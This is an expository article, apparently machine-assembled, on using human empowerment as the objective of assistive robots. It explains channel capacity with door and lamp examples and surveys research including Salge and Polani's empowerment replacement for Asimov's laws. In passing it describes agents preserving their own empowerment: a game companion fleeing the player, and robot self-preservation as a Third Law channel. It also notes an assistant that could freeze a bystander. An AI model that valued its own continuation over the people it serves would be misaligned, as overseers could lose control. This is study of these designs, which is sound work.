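# Human empowerment as a robot's objective: definitions, choices and limits

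## What empowerment measures

Human empowerment is a measure of how much control a person has over what happens next, and some researchers propose it as the objective of robots that help people. A robot with this objective acts so that the person keeps or gains control, and leaves the person to decide what to do with it. It does not try to work out what the person wants. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending signals, and its unit is the bit. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005 as a general drive for a single animal or machine acting on its own behalf. Here, "robot" means any agent that assists people, with or without a body.

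### Helping without guessing the goal

Most work on assistance has the robot infer the person's goal from their actions and then help with that goal. *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how this goes wrong with a person who faces four doors, A to D, that a robot operates. The person is heading for C, but the robot infers B and opens the wrong door. It could instead open both B and C without knowing which one the person wants. Also opening A or D would not give the person more options, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C.

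Du and colleagues also ran a test in a small grid world. A simulated person, hemmed in by heavy blocks, walked straight towards a goal that the robot could not see, and the robot could move the blocks. The person started boxed in at the centre. When the robot had a list of two possible goals that included the true one, goal inference succeeded in all 100 trials and the person needed 2.57 steps on average. When the list left out the true goal, the person reached it in 55% of trials, and when the robot treated every cell as a possible goal, in 50%. In the failed trials the robot was wrong or unsure about the goal and pushed a block on top of it. The person then stopped next to the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, and nothing changed until time ran out at 1,000 steps. A robot that increased the person's empowerment instead succeeded in 100% of trials, though the person took more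 steps (4.8). The test used a simulated person and only one inference method, and Du and colleagues conclude that inference is the better choice when the list of goals is short and correct.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, have a more general worry about inference. They cite work arguing that people's goals change, that observers cannot pin them down, and that predictions of them stay uncertain whatever one does. If that is right, a longer list of candidates won't cure the problem. (They do not adopt empowerment as the remedy, and build a different measure of a person's power.)

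### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Three ideas from information theory go into the definition, and small numbers are enough to show how each one works.

Entropy is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it. For an outcome X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to predict. Three equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. For a fixed number of outcomes, entropy is greatest when all are equally likely.

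Mutual information is the number of bits that one random quantity tells, on average, about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

The second term is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to set a switch X up or down, and Y is the state of a lamp. If the lamp always follows the switch, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp turns on or off at random regardless of the switch, it is 0. If the lamp matches the switch nine times in ten, it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information is therefore high only when the outcomes vary and the input determines which one occurs. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes this as a combination of variety and controllability, and links it to the cybernetician Ross Ashby's "law of requisite variety".

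Mutual information depends on how the sender uses the channel. Someone who leaves the switch up nine times in ten gets only 0.47 bits out of a perfectly obedient lamp, although nothing is wrong with the lamp. Channel capacity removes this dependence. It is the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input, p(x):

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

For the obedient lamp the capacity is 1 bit, however lazily anyone uses the switch.

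A second difference between mutual information and capacity matters for a measure of control. Mutual information is symmetric and does not distinguish causation from correlation. Seeing open umbrellas helps predict whether the street is wet, but opening an umbrella does not wet the street. Capacity, as the empowerment literature uses it, assumes that someone can set the input freely and then observe what follows. If an agent opened umbrellas at random, the wetness of the street would not depend on its choices, so the capacity from umbrellas to streets would be zero.

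### The definition of 2005

A model of an agent in its surroundings needs a few more terms. Time runs in steps. A state describes the situation at one step, an action is something the agent can do in that step, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, treat everything between the agent's actions and its later perceptions as a communication channel. The agent "sends" a sequence of n actions, and its own sensor "receives" some reading n steps after the start. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel. Written for a given starting state s, with A₁ to Aₙ for the actions and Sₙ for the sensor reading at the end, it is

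$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n \mid s).$$

The number n is the horizon. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions on sequences of actions. The agent chooses each sequence at the start and does not adjust it in response to what it observes along the way. The received signal is what the agent can perceive, so a change that its sensor never detects does not count. In the examples that follow, the sensor reports the full state, so "later state" refers to both the state and the received signal.

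*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) gives the simplest case of an agent without control, one that has a hundred different actions but always perceives the same result. Its empowerment is zero. An agent that can reliably bring about two results that it can tell apart has 1 bit of empowerment.

The formula includes the starting state because the same action can have different effects in different states. Suppose that moving a switch up turns the lamp on in one room and off in another. In either room, the switch gives 1 bit of control. Someone who pools the two rooms and forgets which is which will find no relation between switch and lamp, and will compute zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that, in general, the empowerment of an agent that cannot tell the states apart is never higher than the average empowerment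 across the separate states.

In a deterministic world, where each action sequence has exactly one result, the formula becomes a count. Once the actions are known, nothing about the later state remains uncertain, so H(Sₙ | A₁,…,Aₙ) is zero and only the entropy of the later state is left to maximise. That entropy is greatest when every reachable state is equally likely, and the agent can arrange this by choosing one sequence for each reachable state with equal probability. The result is

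$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \log_2(\text{number of states reachable in } n \text{ steps}).$$

On an endless square grid where the agent can step in four directions or stand still, Klyubin and colleagues give the number of cells within n steps as 2n² + 2n + 1. Empowerment is therefore log₂ 5 (2.32 bits) for one step and log₂ 13 (3.70 bits) for two, wherever the agent stands. In a 10-by-10 maze, where walls make empowerment depend on position, they found one-step values from 1 bit in the tightest spots to 2.32 bits in the open, and ten-step values from 4.50 to 6.41 bits. Ten-step values tended to be high in cells with a short average walking distance to all the others, although the program was not told which cells were corridors or dead ends.

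### Two rooms and a door

A smaller world is easier to work through by hand. Six cells, numbered 1 to 6, lie in a row, and a door between cells 3 and 4 divides them into two rooms. A person starts in cell 3 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. A blocked move leaves the person in place. For now the door is either open or shut, and the definition will later include a robot that operates it.

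| Door | Horizon | Cells the person can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 1 | 2, 3 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Shut | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| Open | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| Open | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits |

With the door shut and one step to take, the person has three actions but only two possible results, because moving right and staying both end in cell 3. If the person chooses each action with equal probability, they end in cell 3 two times in three, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. Putting half the probability on moving left makes the two cells equally likely and raises the mutual information to 1 bit. This is why the definition takes a maximum instead of counting actions or assuming that the agent picks them evenly.

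Each extra bit of empowerment means a person can reach twice as many states, so going from one reachable state to two adds one bit, while going from 100 to 101 adds about 0.014 bits.

Counting the reachable cells also gives the wrong answer once actions can fail. Suppose that a step to the left works nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the person where they were. With the door shut and one step to take, the person can still end up in cell 2 or cell 3. But finding them in cell 3 no longer shows that they meant to be there, so the capacity drops from 1 bit to about 0.76. The best distribution over actions is no longer obvious, and an iterative algorithm has to find it.

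### Scoring a state and choosing an action

The distribution that reaches the maximum in the formula is used to calculate empowerment, not to choose the agent's actions. In cell 3, with the door open and a horizon of two steps, this distribution gives each of the five reachable cells a chance of one in five. An agent that followed it would end up in cell 1 a fifth of the time, but nobody proposes that the agent should follow it. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest imagining the agent without its controller, as a body that could act in many ways. Empowerment measures what that body could do. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) make the same point about people, whose behaviour the maximising distribution does not predict.

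The 2005 papers could confuse readers because they also described the maximising distribution as the one an agent should follow to get the most information into its sensor. That description is correct, but this is seldom anyone's goal.

Choosing an action takes a separate step. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, describe the usual rule. The agent lists its possible actions, works out which state each would lead to, computes the empowerment of each of those states, and takes the action that leads to the highest. If an action can lead to several states, it uses the average of their scores. (An agent could also score every state in the world and plan a route to the best one, but this is rarely feasible.)

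In the two rooms with the door open and a horizon of two steps, the scores for cells 1 to 6 are 1.58, 2, 2.32, 2.32, 2 and 1.58 bits. An agent that starts in cell 2 and maximises its own empowerment steps into cell 3. It then stays there or moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4, which have the same score. It never visits cell 1, although cell 3's score depends partly on the agent being able to reach cell 1.

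Salge and Polani illustrate the distinction with a cliff. An agent that maximises its empowerment may well stand where it could jump off, because the jump leads to a state it could not otherwise reach, and the formula counts that state. But it does not jump, because it chooses actions by the empowerment of the state where it would land, and this is lower at the bottom, where it would be broken or face a long climb back. This assumes that the agent has a correct model of what a fall does and that it cannot slip. If it might slip, the same rule keeps it a little back from the edge, because near the edge it can no longer be certain of staying up.

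### Keeping options open

The idea behind empowerment predates the formula. Heinz von Foerster ended *On Constructing a Reality* (1973), an essay on the nervous system, with what he called the ethical imperative: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." He gave no way of counting the choices. Salge and Polani name Oesterreich as another forerunner. In 1979 he argued that agents should act so that their different actions lead to perceivably different outcomes, which he called "Effizienzdivergenz", or efficiency divergence. This is closer to the later definition of empowerment because, in both, a choice between actions with the same result adds nothing.

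In Othello, a player with more available moves, or more "mobility", is usually better off, other things being equal. Klyubin and colleagues saw a similar advantage in sugar around a bacterium, rank among chimpanzees and money in a bank account, each of which increases what the bacterium, chimpanzee or account holder can do. Death gives evolution only sparse feedback about behaviour, so they conjectured that organisms might carry some general, local signal of how good their present situation is, and proposed empowerment as a candidate. According to Salge and colleagues, the work up to 2013 did not settle whether organisms behave according to such a signal.

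Empowerment has had clearer results as a drive for machines. Salge and Polani cite 2011 work in which Jung and colleagues used it to balance a single and a double pendulum and to steady a bicycle, with no reward for staying upright. A pendulum's empowerment is high when it is upright because a small push can send it either way. But Salge and colleagues point out that a machine driven by empowerment will not go to the state somebody wants it to reach if that state has low empowerment. The machine keeps its options open but has no reason to use them. This matters less when a robot maximises a person's empowerment, because the person can use the options to pursue their own goals.

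## Defining a person's empowerment under a robot's policy

The 2005 formula covers one agent and treats any other agent as part of the channel. Applying it to a person near a robot therefore requires specifying what the robot will do while the person acts. For example, a person in front of a door has more or less control depending on how the robot operates the door.

### From two agents to one channel

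The starting point is a rule for how the world changes when both of them act. In state s, the person takes action a_h and the robot takes action a_r, and the joint transition rule gives the probability of each next state s′:

$$P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r).$$

Both act at the same time, so the robot cannot respond to the person's action until the next step. The robot's policy, π_r, gives the probability that it takes each action in state s. Weighting the joint rule by these probabilities and adding up removes the robot's action from the formula:

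$$P_{\pi_r}(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\; P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r).$$

What remains looks like a world with only the person in it. The robot is now part of how that world behaves, like the weather or a stiff lock. For a horizon of n steps, with a₁ to aₙ for the person's actions, the rule applies once per step, and a sum over the states in between gives the probability of each final state:

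$$P_{\pi_r}(s_n \mid s_0, a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_{s_1,\dots,s_{n-1}} \;\prod_{t=1}^{n} P_{\pi_r}(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t).$$

This is a channel from the person's action sequences to later states. Its capacity is human empowerment, the person's empowerment given what the robot does:

$$\mathcal{E}^{h}_n(s \mid \pi_r) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s, \pi_r).$$

The maximum is over the person's actions only, and the robot's policy stays fixed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write the averaging step in this form, but in their definition of capacity, the person can react along the way and the whole path counts, not just the last state.

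In the formula, the robot draws a new action at every step. If a robot instead makes one random decision and sticks to it, the state has to include that decision. Otherwise the formula describes a robot that makes the decision again at every step.

### A door that opens at random

Suppose the robot in the two-room example sets the door open or shut at each step, and the setting applies to the person's move in that step. The person is in cell 3 and the horizon is one step. As before, the person's empowerment is 1 bit if the door is always shut and 1.58 bits if it is always open.

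Now suppose that the robot tosses a fair coin at each step to set the door. The person does not see the door before moving, and only their cell counts as the outcome. Averaging over the coin gives this channel:

| Person's action | Ends in cell 2 | Ends in cell 3 | Ends in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Staying and moving right form a Z-channel: staying always leaves the person in the same cell, and moving right fails half the time, which also leaves them there. If the person chooses only between these two actions and moves right with probability x, they land in cell 4 with probability x/2, and the coin leaves x bits of uncertainty on average once the action is known. The mutual information is therefore h(x/2) − x, where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. It peaks at x = 2/5, where it equals 0.72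 − 0.40 = 0.32 bits, or exactly log₂(5/4).

Moving left leads to cell 2, which neither of the other actions can reach. When two groups of inputs never share an output, their capacities C₁ and C₂ combine by the rule

$$2^{C} = 2^{C_1} + 2^{C_2}.$$

A channel with only one input has a capacity of 0, so the total is log₂(1 + 5/4) = log₂(2.25), or about 1.17 bits. The distribution that achieves it puts probability 4/9 on left, 3/9 on staying and 2/9 on right.

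If the person sees the same random door before moving, their empowerment is 1 bit when it is shut and 1.58 bits when it is open. Each happens half the time, so the average is 1.29 bits, which is 0.12 bits more than when they can't see the door before moving. The door is open equally often in both cases, so this difference is due only to unpredictability. The average is still 0.29 bits lower than with a door that is always open, because this one is shut half the time.

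The figure of 1.29 treats the door's position as part of the starting state, so that it is known both when the person chooses and when the outcome is read. Separating the two gives a less tidy picture:

| When the door's position is known | Human empowerment |
|---|---|
| Never | 1.17 bits |
| Before the move, but not when reading the outcome | 1.17 bits |
| Only when reading the outcome | 1.27 bits |
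| Both | 1.29 bits |

A person who can see the door surely has an advantage, but the second row doesn't reflect it because capacity measures how much the outcome reveals about the choice. A record that the person ended in cell 3 doesn't show whether they preferred it or settled for it because the door was shut. The last row covers a person who remembers what they saw. Someone who learns only afterwards whether the door was open gets most of the same bits, even though they learn it too late to help them choose.

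Hidden randomness can reduce a person's empowerment to zero. The switch that worked in opposite ways in two rooms gave zero bits to someone who forgot which room was which. A robot that secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the wires between switch and lamp puts the person in the same position. Letting them see the wiring restores the full bit.

The rule that pooling states never gives more than their average empowerment also applies when the robot chooses its action at random. Over a single step, such a robot therefore cannot give the person more empowerment than the best robot that always takes the same action in a given state.

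### Hidden rules and commitments

"Unpredictable" here means random given the starting state, but a person can also fail to predict a robot that is not random at all. Suppose a door follows a fixed timetable that the robot has never shown anyone. If the state includes the time, the formula contains no randomness and gives 1.58 bits whenever the timetable has the door open. The maximum over the person's actions is the best that anyone could do with the channel, including someone who knew the timetable, so the score is the same whether or not the person knows it.

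For the empowerment value to reflect what the person can see, the robot must leave the timetable out of the starting state and average over the door's positions, as in the 1.17-bit calculation. The robot therefore needs a model of the person's view as well as its own.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* concludes from this that a robot that maximises channel capacity has no reason to make commitments, because it does not model what the person believes about it. Heitzig and Potham's own measure depends on how the person would act given their beliefs, so a commitment can increase it. In their example, a perfectly rational person thinks that the robot might do anything it has not ruled out. The robot then does at least as well, and usually better, by committing at the start to the policy it would have chosen anyway, because the person can then plan around it.

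### What the robot will do during the horizon

The formula works for any robot policy, and the sources differ over which one to use. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take the robot's policy as fixed and known, which is the natural choice if the robot can forecast its own behaviour. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) do the same in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which studies what happens to a bystander when an assistant helps somebody else. They let the assistant follow the policy it has learned, and use the person's actual behaviour in place of the maximum.

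Yang and colleagues also need a baseline for what the bystander's empowerment would have been without help, and for this they use an assistant that acts uniformly at random. The random door suggests some caution here. Random actions add noise, which lowers empowerment by itself, so a comparison with a random assistant may understate what the bystander loses compared with an assistant that stands still. (It could also go the other way, since an assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free somebody.)

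A passive robot is simpler to handle because its earlier actions are not undone and it takes no further action during the horizon. Du and colleagues' formula does not include a robot policy. Taken literally, the formula applies the single-agent definition to the person and leaves anything the robot does during the horizon to the model of the environment.

At the pessimistic end, one can assume that the robot will choose whatever policy leaves the person with the least:

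$$\min_{\pi_r}\; \mathcal{E}^{h}_n(s \mid \pi_r).$$

In the two-room example, a hostile robot shuts the door, leaving the person with 1 bit of empowerment. In the lamp example, it reduces the person's empowerment most by tossing a coin. None of these sources uses a hostile robot as its main assumption, but Heitzig and Potham suggest a weaker version. The robot would plan as though, with some small probability, it might turn into an agent that acts at random or even tries to minimise people's power. They expect this to make people less dependent on the robot and to protect them if it fails. For example, a robot that plans this way should prefer wedging the door open to holding it open.

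An agent's behaviour can depend heavily on what it assumes about another agent. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* describes a 2016 game study by Guckelsberger and colleagues in which a computer-controlled companion maximised its own empowerment. The companion's model treated all of the human player's actions as equally likely, including shooting an arrow that would kill the companion, so the companion avoided standing where the player could hit it. When the researchers changed the model to assume that the player would never take an action that destroyed all the companion's empowerment, the companion became less inclined to flee. Human empowerment reverses the roles but uses the same calculation, so a robot that models its own later actions as random will tend to help the person by keeping out of their way.

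Finally, a robot can respond to what the person does, so that the person has some of their influence through the robot. This takes at least two steps, since the robot has to observe something before it can react. Suppose the door is shut, but the robot opens it for the next step whenever the person pushes against it. Suppose also that the state records the push. From cell 3, the person can push and then walk through to cell 4. With a horizon of two they can reach cells 1 to 4, which gives 2 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if the door were always shut and 2.32 if it were always open.

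Salge and Polani point out that the robot's response only has to be consistent, not appropriate. A robot that opens the door when waved away and shuts it when beckoned gives the person as many bits of empowerment as one that does the reverse, if the two gestures are equally easy to make. They argue that a person could learn such responses and use them as a simple command language. They measure this kind of influence mainly with a separate channel from the person's actions to the robot's state.

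### When several agents probe at once

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent in a simulated group its own empowerment. The groups include a pair of coupled pendulums and a flock of 125 agents. The paper treats each agent's actions as signals sent to that agent's own future state, and the other agents' actions as interference. Engineers call this an interference channel, and also use it to describe radio links that disturb each other.

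The noise each agent receives depends on how the others use their channels, which in turn depends on the noise they receive. Shah and colleagues solve this by having the agents take turns choosing the distribution over their actions that maximises their own empowerment, given the others' current distributions, until no agent changes its distribution. The result is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can increase its empowerment by changing its distribution alone. Under certain conditions there is only one equilibrium, and the procedure reaches it from any starting point.

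The agents then choose real actions. A selfish agent picks the action that leads to the highest empowerment for itself, while an altruistic agent maximizes the empowerment of another agent that it has been assigned. Both treat the others' actions in that step as zero. The method therefore assumes that the others are passive while an agent chooses, but that they probe the world at full strength when the agent calculates the empowerment that follows.

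The second assumption is rather pessimistic for a helper. The altruistic agent uses the same equilibrium, in which its own later actions are noise chosen to maximise its own influence, so it helps the other agent now but calculates as though it will stop helping afterwards.

Third parties are part of a person's channel, just as the robot is. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on a user's empowerment, they modelled the bystander as moving at random. In some layouts the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, and they suggest that it had less reason to do so because the calculation already accounted for the bystander's movements. This is a hypothesis, and the random door example suggests the opposite. If the calculation treats a frozen bystander as still, freezing them removes noise and raises the user's score.

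### The policy that sets its own score

The robot's policy defines the channel whose capacity measures the person's empowerment, and the robot uses that measure to choose its policy. The score for a state therefore depends on the policy being chosen, whereas in most planning problems the reward for reaching a state is fixed beforehand.

The two rooms show how this can go wrong. Suppose again that the robot opens or shuts the door at each step and chooses, as usual, the action that leads to the state with the highest empowerment. The person is in cell 3 and the horizon is one step. If the robot expects to keep the door shut from the next step on, it gains nothing by opening it now. An open door might let the person into cell 4, but cells 3 and 4 each have an empowerment of 1 bit once the door is shut again. The robot may as well leave the door shut, which makes its expectation come true. A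 robot that expects to keep the door open also has no reason to prefer either action, because both cells then have an empowerment of 1.58 bits. Both policies therefore satisfy the rule when each is judged by the empowerment it expects, but the person is better off if the door stays open.

The circle does not make the measure meaningless. Each policy has a definite score, and comparing whole policies from the same starting state favours the open door. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make such a comparison in a world where the robot either lets a person flip seven switches or lets them move towards one of four goals. Over three steps the first policy gives 9 bits and the second 3.70. (The person's goals are out of reach under the first, which is an objection to what capacity counts and not to the comparison.)

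Over a longer period the policy also determines which states the person and the robot get into. Yang and colleagues therefore add up empowerment along the way. With the capacity defined above in place of their version, the total is

$$J(\pi_r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}\!\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, \mathcal{E}^{h}_n(S_t \mid \pi_r)\right],$$

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The policy appears twice, once in the states that occur and once in the score of each state. As the robot learns, its reward changes with it. Heitzig and Potham note the same feature in their own measure and class it as "performative reinforcement learning", the study of problems in which a policy alters the rewards it earns.

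Assuming that the robot is passive removes the circularity. If the door stays where the robot leaves it, opening it leads to a state with 1.58 bits of empowerment and leaving it shut leads to one with 1 bit, whatever the robot's policy is. But this assumption leaves out help the robot would give later, so a robot that opens the door when pushed scores no better than one that never opens it.

### What the robot needs to know

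To calculate human empowerment, a robot needs a model of how the world responds to the person's actions and its own, a list of the actions available to the person, and some assumption about its own behaviour. Salge and Polani add that it must be able to distinguish the person from their surroundings and know what they can perceive, which they admit is not trivial. The model only has to link actions and present perceptions to later perceptions over the short term, and does not have to be a complete theory of the world. The same calculation then applies to many situations and kinds of robot.

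The robot's estimate of a person's empowerment depends as much on the list of actions it assumes they can take as on the physics. In their grid world, Du and colleagues had the robot assume that the person could step into any free neighbouring cell. If a robot wrongly assumes that the person in cell 3 can open the door unaided, it will calculate no benefit from opening it for them.

Gaps in the robot's model lower the empowerment it calculates, just as real noise does. If the door always works but the robot's model gives an even chance that it is jammed, the robot will calculate 1.17 bits instead of the true 1.58. Salge and Polani expect such a robot to undervalue situations that it has not yet learned to predict. This is a practical risk for the person, because a robot that does not understand a tool may calculate little loss from taking it away.

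The robot does not need to know the person's goal. It needs to know how they usually behave only if it uses the variant based on their actual policy. Heitzig and Potham's robot also needs a model of how the person would act for each goal they might have, though it does not need to know which goal they do have. A score that ignores goals entirely can rise without helping the person. If the person in cell 3 only wants to get to cell 1, opening the door still adds 0.58 bits but does not help them.

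## Empowerment in place of the three laws of robotics

An early trial of human empowerment was in a video game. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) wanted a companion (a computer-controlled character that helps the player) to behave sensibly even when the game's map or rules changed. A year later, Salge and Polani proposed the same idea as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, reusing two of the game's scenes.

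### A companion in a dungeon

Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted their companion to keep the player able to go on playing, to support the player without getting in the way, and to look after itself so that it could go on helping. They wrote none of this into the companion as rules. For each action a open to it, the companion calculates

$$\alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}^{P} \mid a] + \alpha_C\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}^{C} \mid a] + \alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}^{T} \mid a]$$

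and takes the action with the highest result. The first term is the player's empowerment and the second is the companion's own. The third, transfer empowerment, is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to what the player later perceives. All three are expected values, because the companion cannot be sure what the player will do next. The researchers found the weights by experiment: 0.5 for the player, 0.2 for the companion and 0.3 for transfer. With these weights, and transfer unchanged, the companion gives up one bit of the player's empowerment only if it gains more than 2.5 bits of its own.

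The game is a small dungeon crawler in which the player crosses rooms and corridors and fights enemies on the way to a goal. The player moves first, then the companion, then the enemies. On its turn, each can move one square, shoot in the direction it faces or do nothing. A character dies when its health points run out. Enemies chase or shoot at the nearest opponent. The companion's horizon is two of its own turns.

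In one scene, an enemy is about to shoot the player, and the companion has a clear shot at the enemy. Death would reduce the player's empowerment to zero, so the companion kills the enemy. It does this as long as the player's empowerment has some weight, whatever the other weights are.

In another scene, the player walks through a narrow corridor into the next room. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would stay in the middle of the first room, because it cannot move sideways in a corridor. With a transfer weight of 0.3 or more, it follows the player, because staying behind would cost it its influence on what the player perceives. It also avoids the squares directly beside the player, where it would block a move, and prefers the diagonal ones.

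When enemies threatened the companion and the player at once, the companion first dodged its own attacker and let the player take a hit. It then shot the player's attacker before that enemy could kill the player, and finally dealt with the other enemy. In a repeat of the scene where the player had only one health point left, the companion saved the player and died.

In many games, a character with one health point can do everything that a healthy one can, so a wound removes no options until it kills. Before the researchers adjusted the method, the companion therefore protected the player only if its horizon was longer than the player's remaining health. In Quanta Magazine's interview *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), Salge recalled that the companion ignored the loss of the first eight or nine of ten health points. It also occasionally shot the player, because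 shooting and not shooting had the same score.

Guckelsberger and colleagues corrected this by making injury reduce a character's ability to act. A character's action now succeeds with a probability equal to its current health divided by its full health, and if the action fails, the character does nothing. At half health, a step to the right fails half the time, as it did with the random door, and the empowerment from choosing between stepping right and standing still drops from 1 bit to 0.32.

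The other failure was that the companion tended to flee from a player who might shoot it. Guckelsberger and colleagues reduced this by having it trust the player not to shoot. They think that helpful behaviour needs some trust of this kind, but that a long enough horizon could replace the health correction.

The evidence consists of descriptions of a few hand-built scenes with no human players, and the researchers warn that the weights may not suit other games. The same method can also be used against the player. In *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), characters become opponents by lowering the player's empowerment while raising their own.

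### The case against rules in words

Asimov introduced his laws in the 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two. Asimov later said that the same principles apply to any tool, which should be safe, do what its user wants and not break.

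*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* keeps these aims but objects to expressing them in language. A robot perceives the world so differently from a person that a word like "harm" has no obvious counterpart in its sensor readings. It also has trouble telling which features of a situation a rule applies to. Salge and Polani add that human-level understanding would not be enough, because the words are ambiguous. Lawyers argue over what counts as harm, and people have spent decades interpreting a few short amendments to the US constitution. Obedience is even harder, since the robot would have to interpret any order anyone might give.

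The usual alternative to rules is a switch that stops the robot when a person comes near. In *Asimov's laws won't stop robots harming humans* (The Conversation, 2017), an essay for general readers, Salge points out that stopping can cause harm, because a self-driving car may have to move to avoid a collision and a care robot may have to catch somebody who falls.

### Three channels for three concerns

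Salge and Polani replace each law with a channel capacity:

| Quantity | From | To | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot empowerment | Robot's actions | What the robot perceives | Self-preservation (Third Law) |
| Human empowerment | Person's actions | What the person perceives | Protection (First Law) |
| Human-to-robot empowerment | Person's actions | What the robot perceives | Compliance (Second Law) |

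A broken robot has no influence on anything, so a robot that maximises its own empowerment avoids breaking. Human empowerment extends the same reasoning to the person. The remaining quantity uses the person's actions as input, as human empowerment does, but measures their effect on the robot:

$$\mathcal{E}^{h\to r}_n(s \mid \pi_r) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S^{r}_n \mid s, \pi_r),$$

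where the actions are the person's and Sʳₙ is the robot's sensor reading after n steps. If the person and the robot both perceived everything, this would equal human empowerment. In their simulations Salge and Polani therefore let each of them perceive only their own position.

The game companion used transfer empowerment in the opposite direction, from companion to player. Either direction keeps the two close together, but Salge and Polani give two reasons for measuring it from person to robot. First, a robot can improve that channel by reacting more reliably, while the channel from robot to person depends partly on the person's reactions, which the robot cannot redesign. Second, using the robot-to-person channel rewards the robot for having power over the person. In the dungeon, the companion's influence on the player included its ability to block or shoot them.

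Salge and Polani call the aim "operational proximity", which means that the robot is where the person can affect it, even from a distance. A robot across the room that responds to a wave may qualify, while one behind a nearby wall does not.

### What the scenarios show

Most of the paper's evidence consists of maps. Salge and Polani fix the person's position, calculate one of the three quantities for every position the robot could take, and see where a robot that maximised that quantity would go. In most cases, no robot acts on the maps. The paper states the horizon for only some of the scenarios.

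For robot empowerment, the paper draws on a physical robot that Leu and colleagues built in 2013. The robot followed a person and used a map of its own empowerment to adjust its route. It kept away from walls and avoided a narrow passage between itself and the person. The paper does not state the horizon used. The calculation left out the person's behaviour, so the example shows a robot preserving its own mobility but gives little evidence of how such a robot would treat people.

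A simulation of a similar room adds the person and a safety mechanism that switches the robot off, reducing its empowerment to zero, whenever the two come too close. Salge and Polani forecast the person's next three steps with 2,000 random paths and compare two assumptions about how the person moves. When the forecast is that the person will head for the upper left, the danger zone shifts in that direction, and the robot can stay closer behind them without losing much empowerment. The distance the robot keeps therefore depends on how well it predicts people's movements.

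In the main scenario for human empowerment, a laser beam blocks the person's way but does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets them pass, and low when the robot stands right beside them and obstructs them. The robot has a reason to enter the beam only when the person is close enough to cross it. When the robot is far from both the person and the beam, its exact position makes no difference. The paper gives no horizon for this scenario either. The scenario is the paper's closest equivalent to opening the door in the two-room example, because the robot does not need to find out whether the person wants to cross.

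Salge and Polani also reuse the dungeon scene in which enemies attack both characters, with a horizon of two steps. They use it to show that a weighted sum can produce a sensible sequence of moves even though the companion chooses only one action at a time. They reuse the corridor scene, also with a horizon of two steps, as an example of transfer empowerment keeping a companion near the player.

Two more maps show human-to-robot empowerment, though their horizons aren't stated. The first uses the room with the safety mechanism. A person can switch off a nearby robot by walking towards it, so human-to-robot empowerment is slightly higher in a ring around the person where the mechanism takes effect. The robot's own empowerment begins to fall in the same ring. Salge and Polani explain that control over a shared variable, here the robot's position, is a limited resource, so the robot loses what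 the person gains. Compliance therefore conflicts with self-preservation.

In the other map, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it has a clear line of sight. The values are much higher wherever the robot can see the person and isn't so close that it switches off. Salge and Polani built the copying into the simulation, so the map shows that the quantity is higher when the robot responds to the person, but not that a robot would discover a useful response by itself.

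### Combining the three

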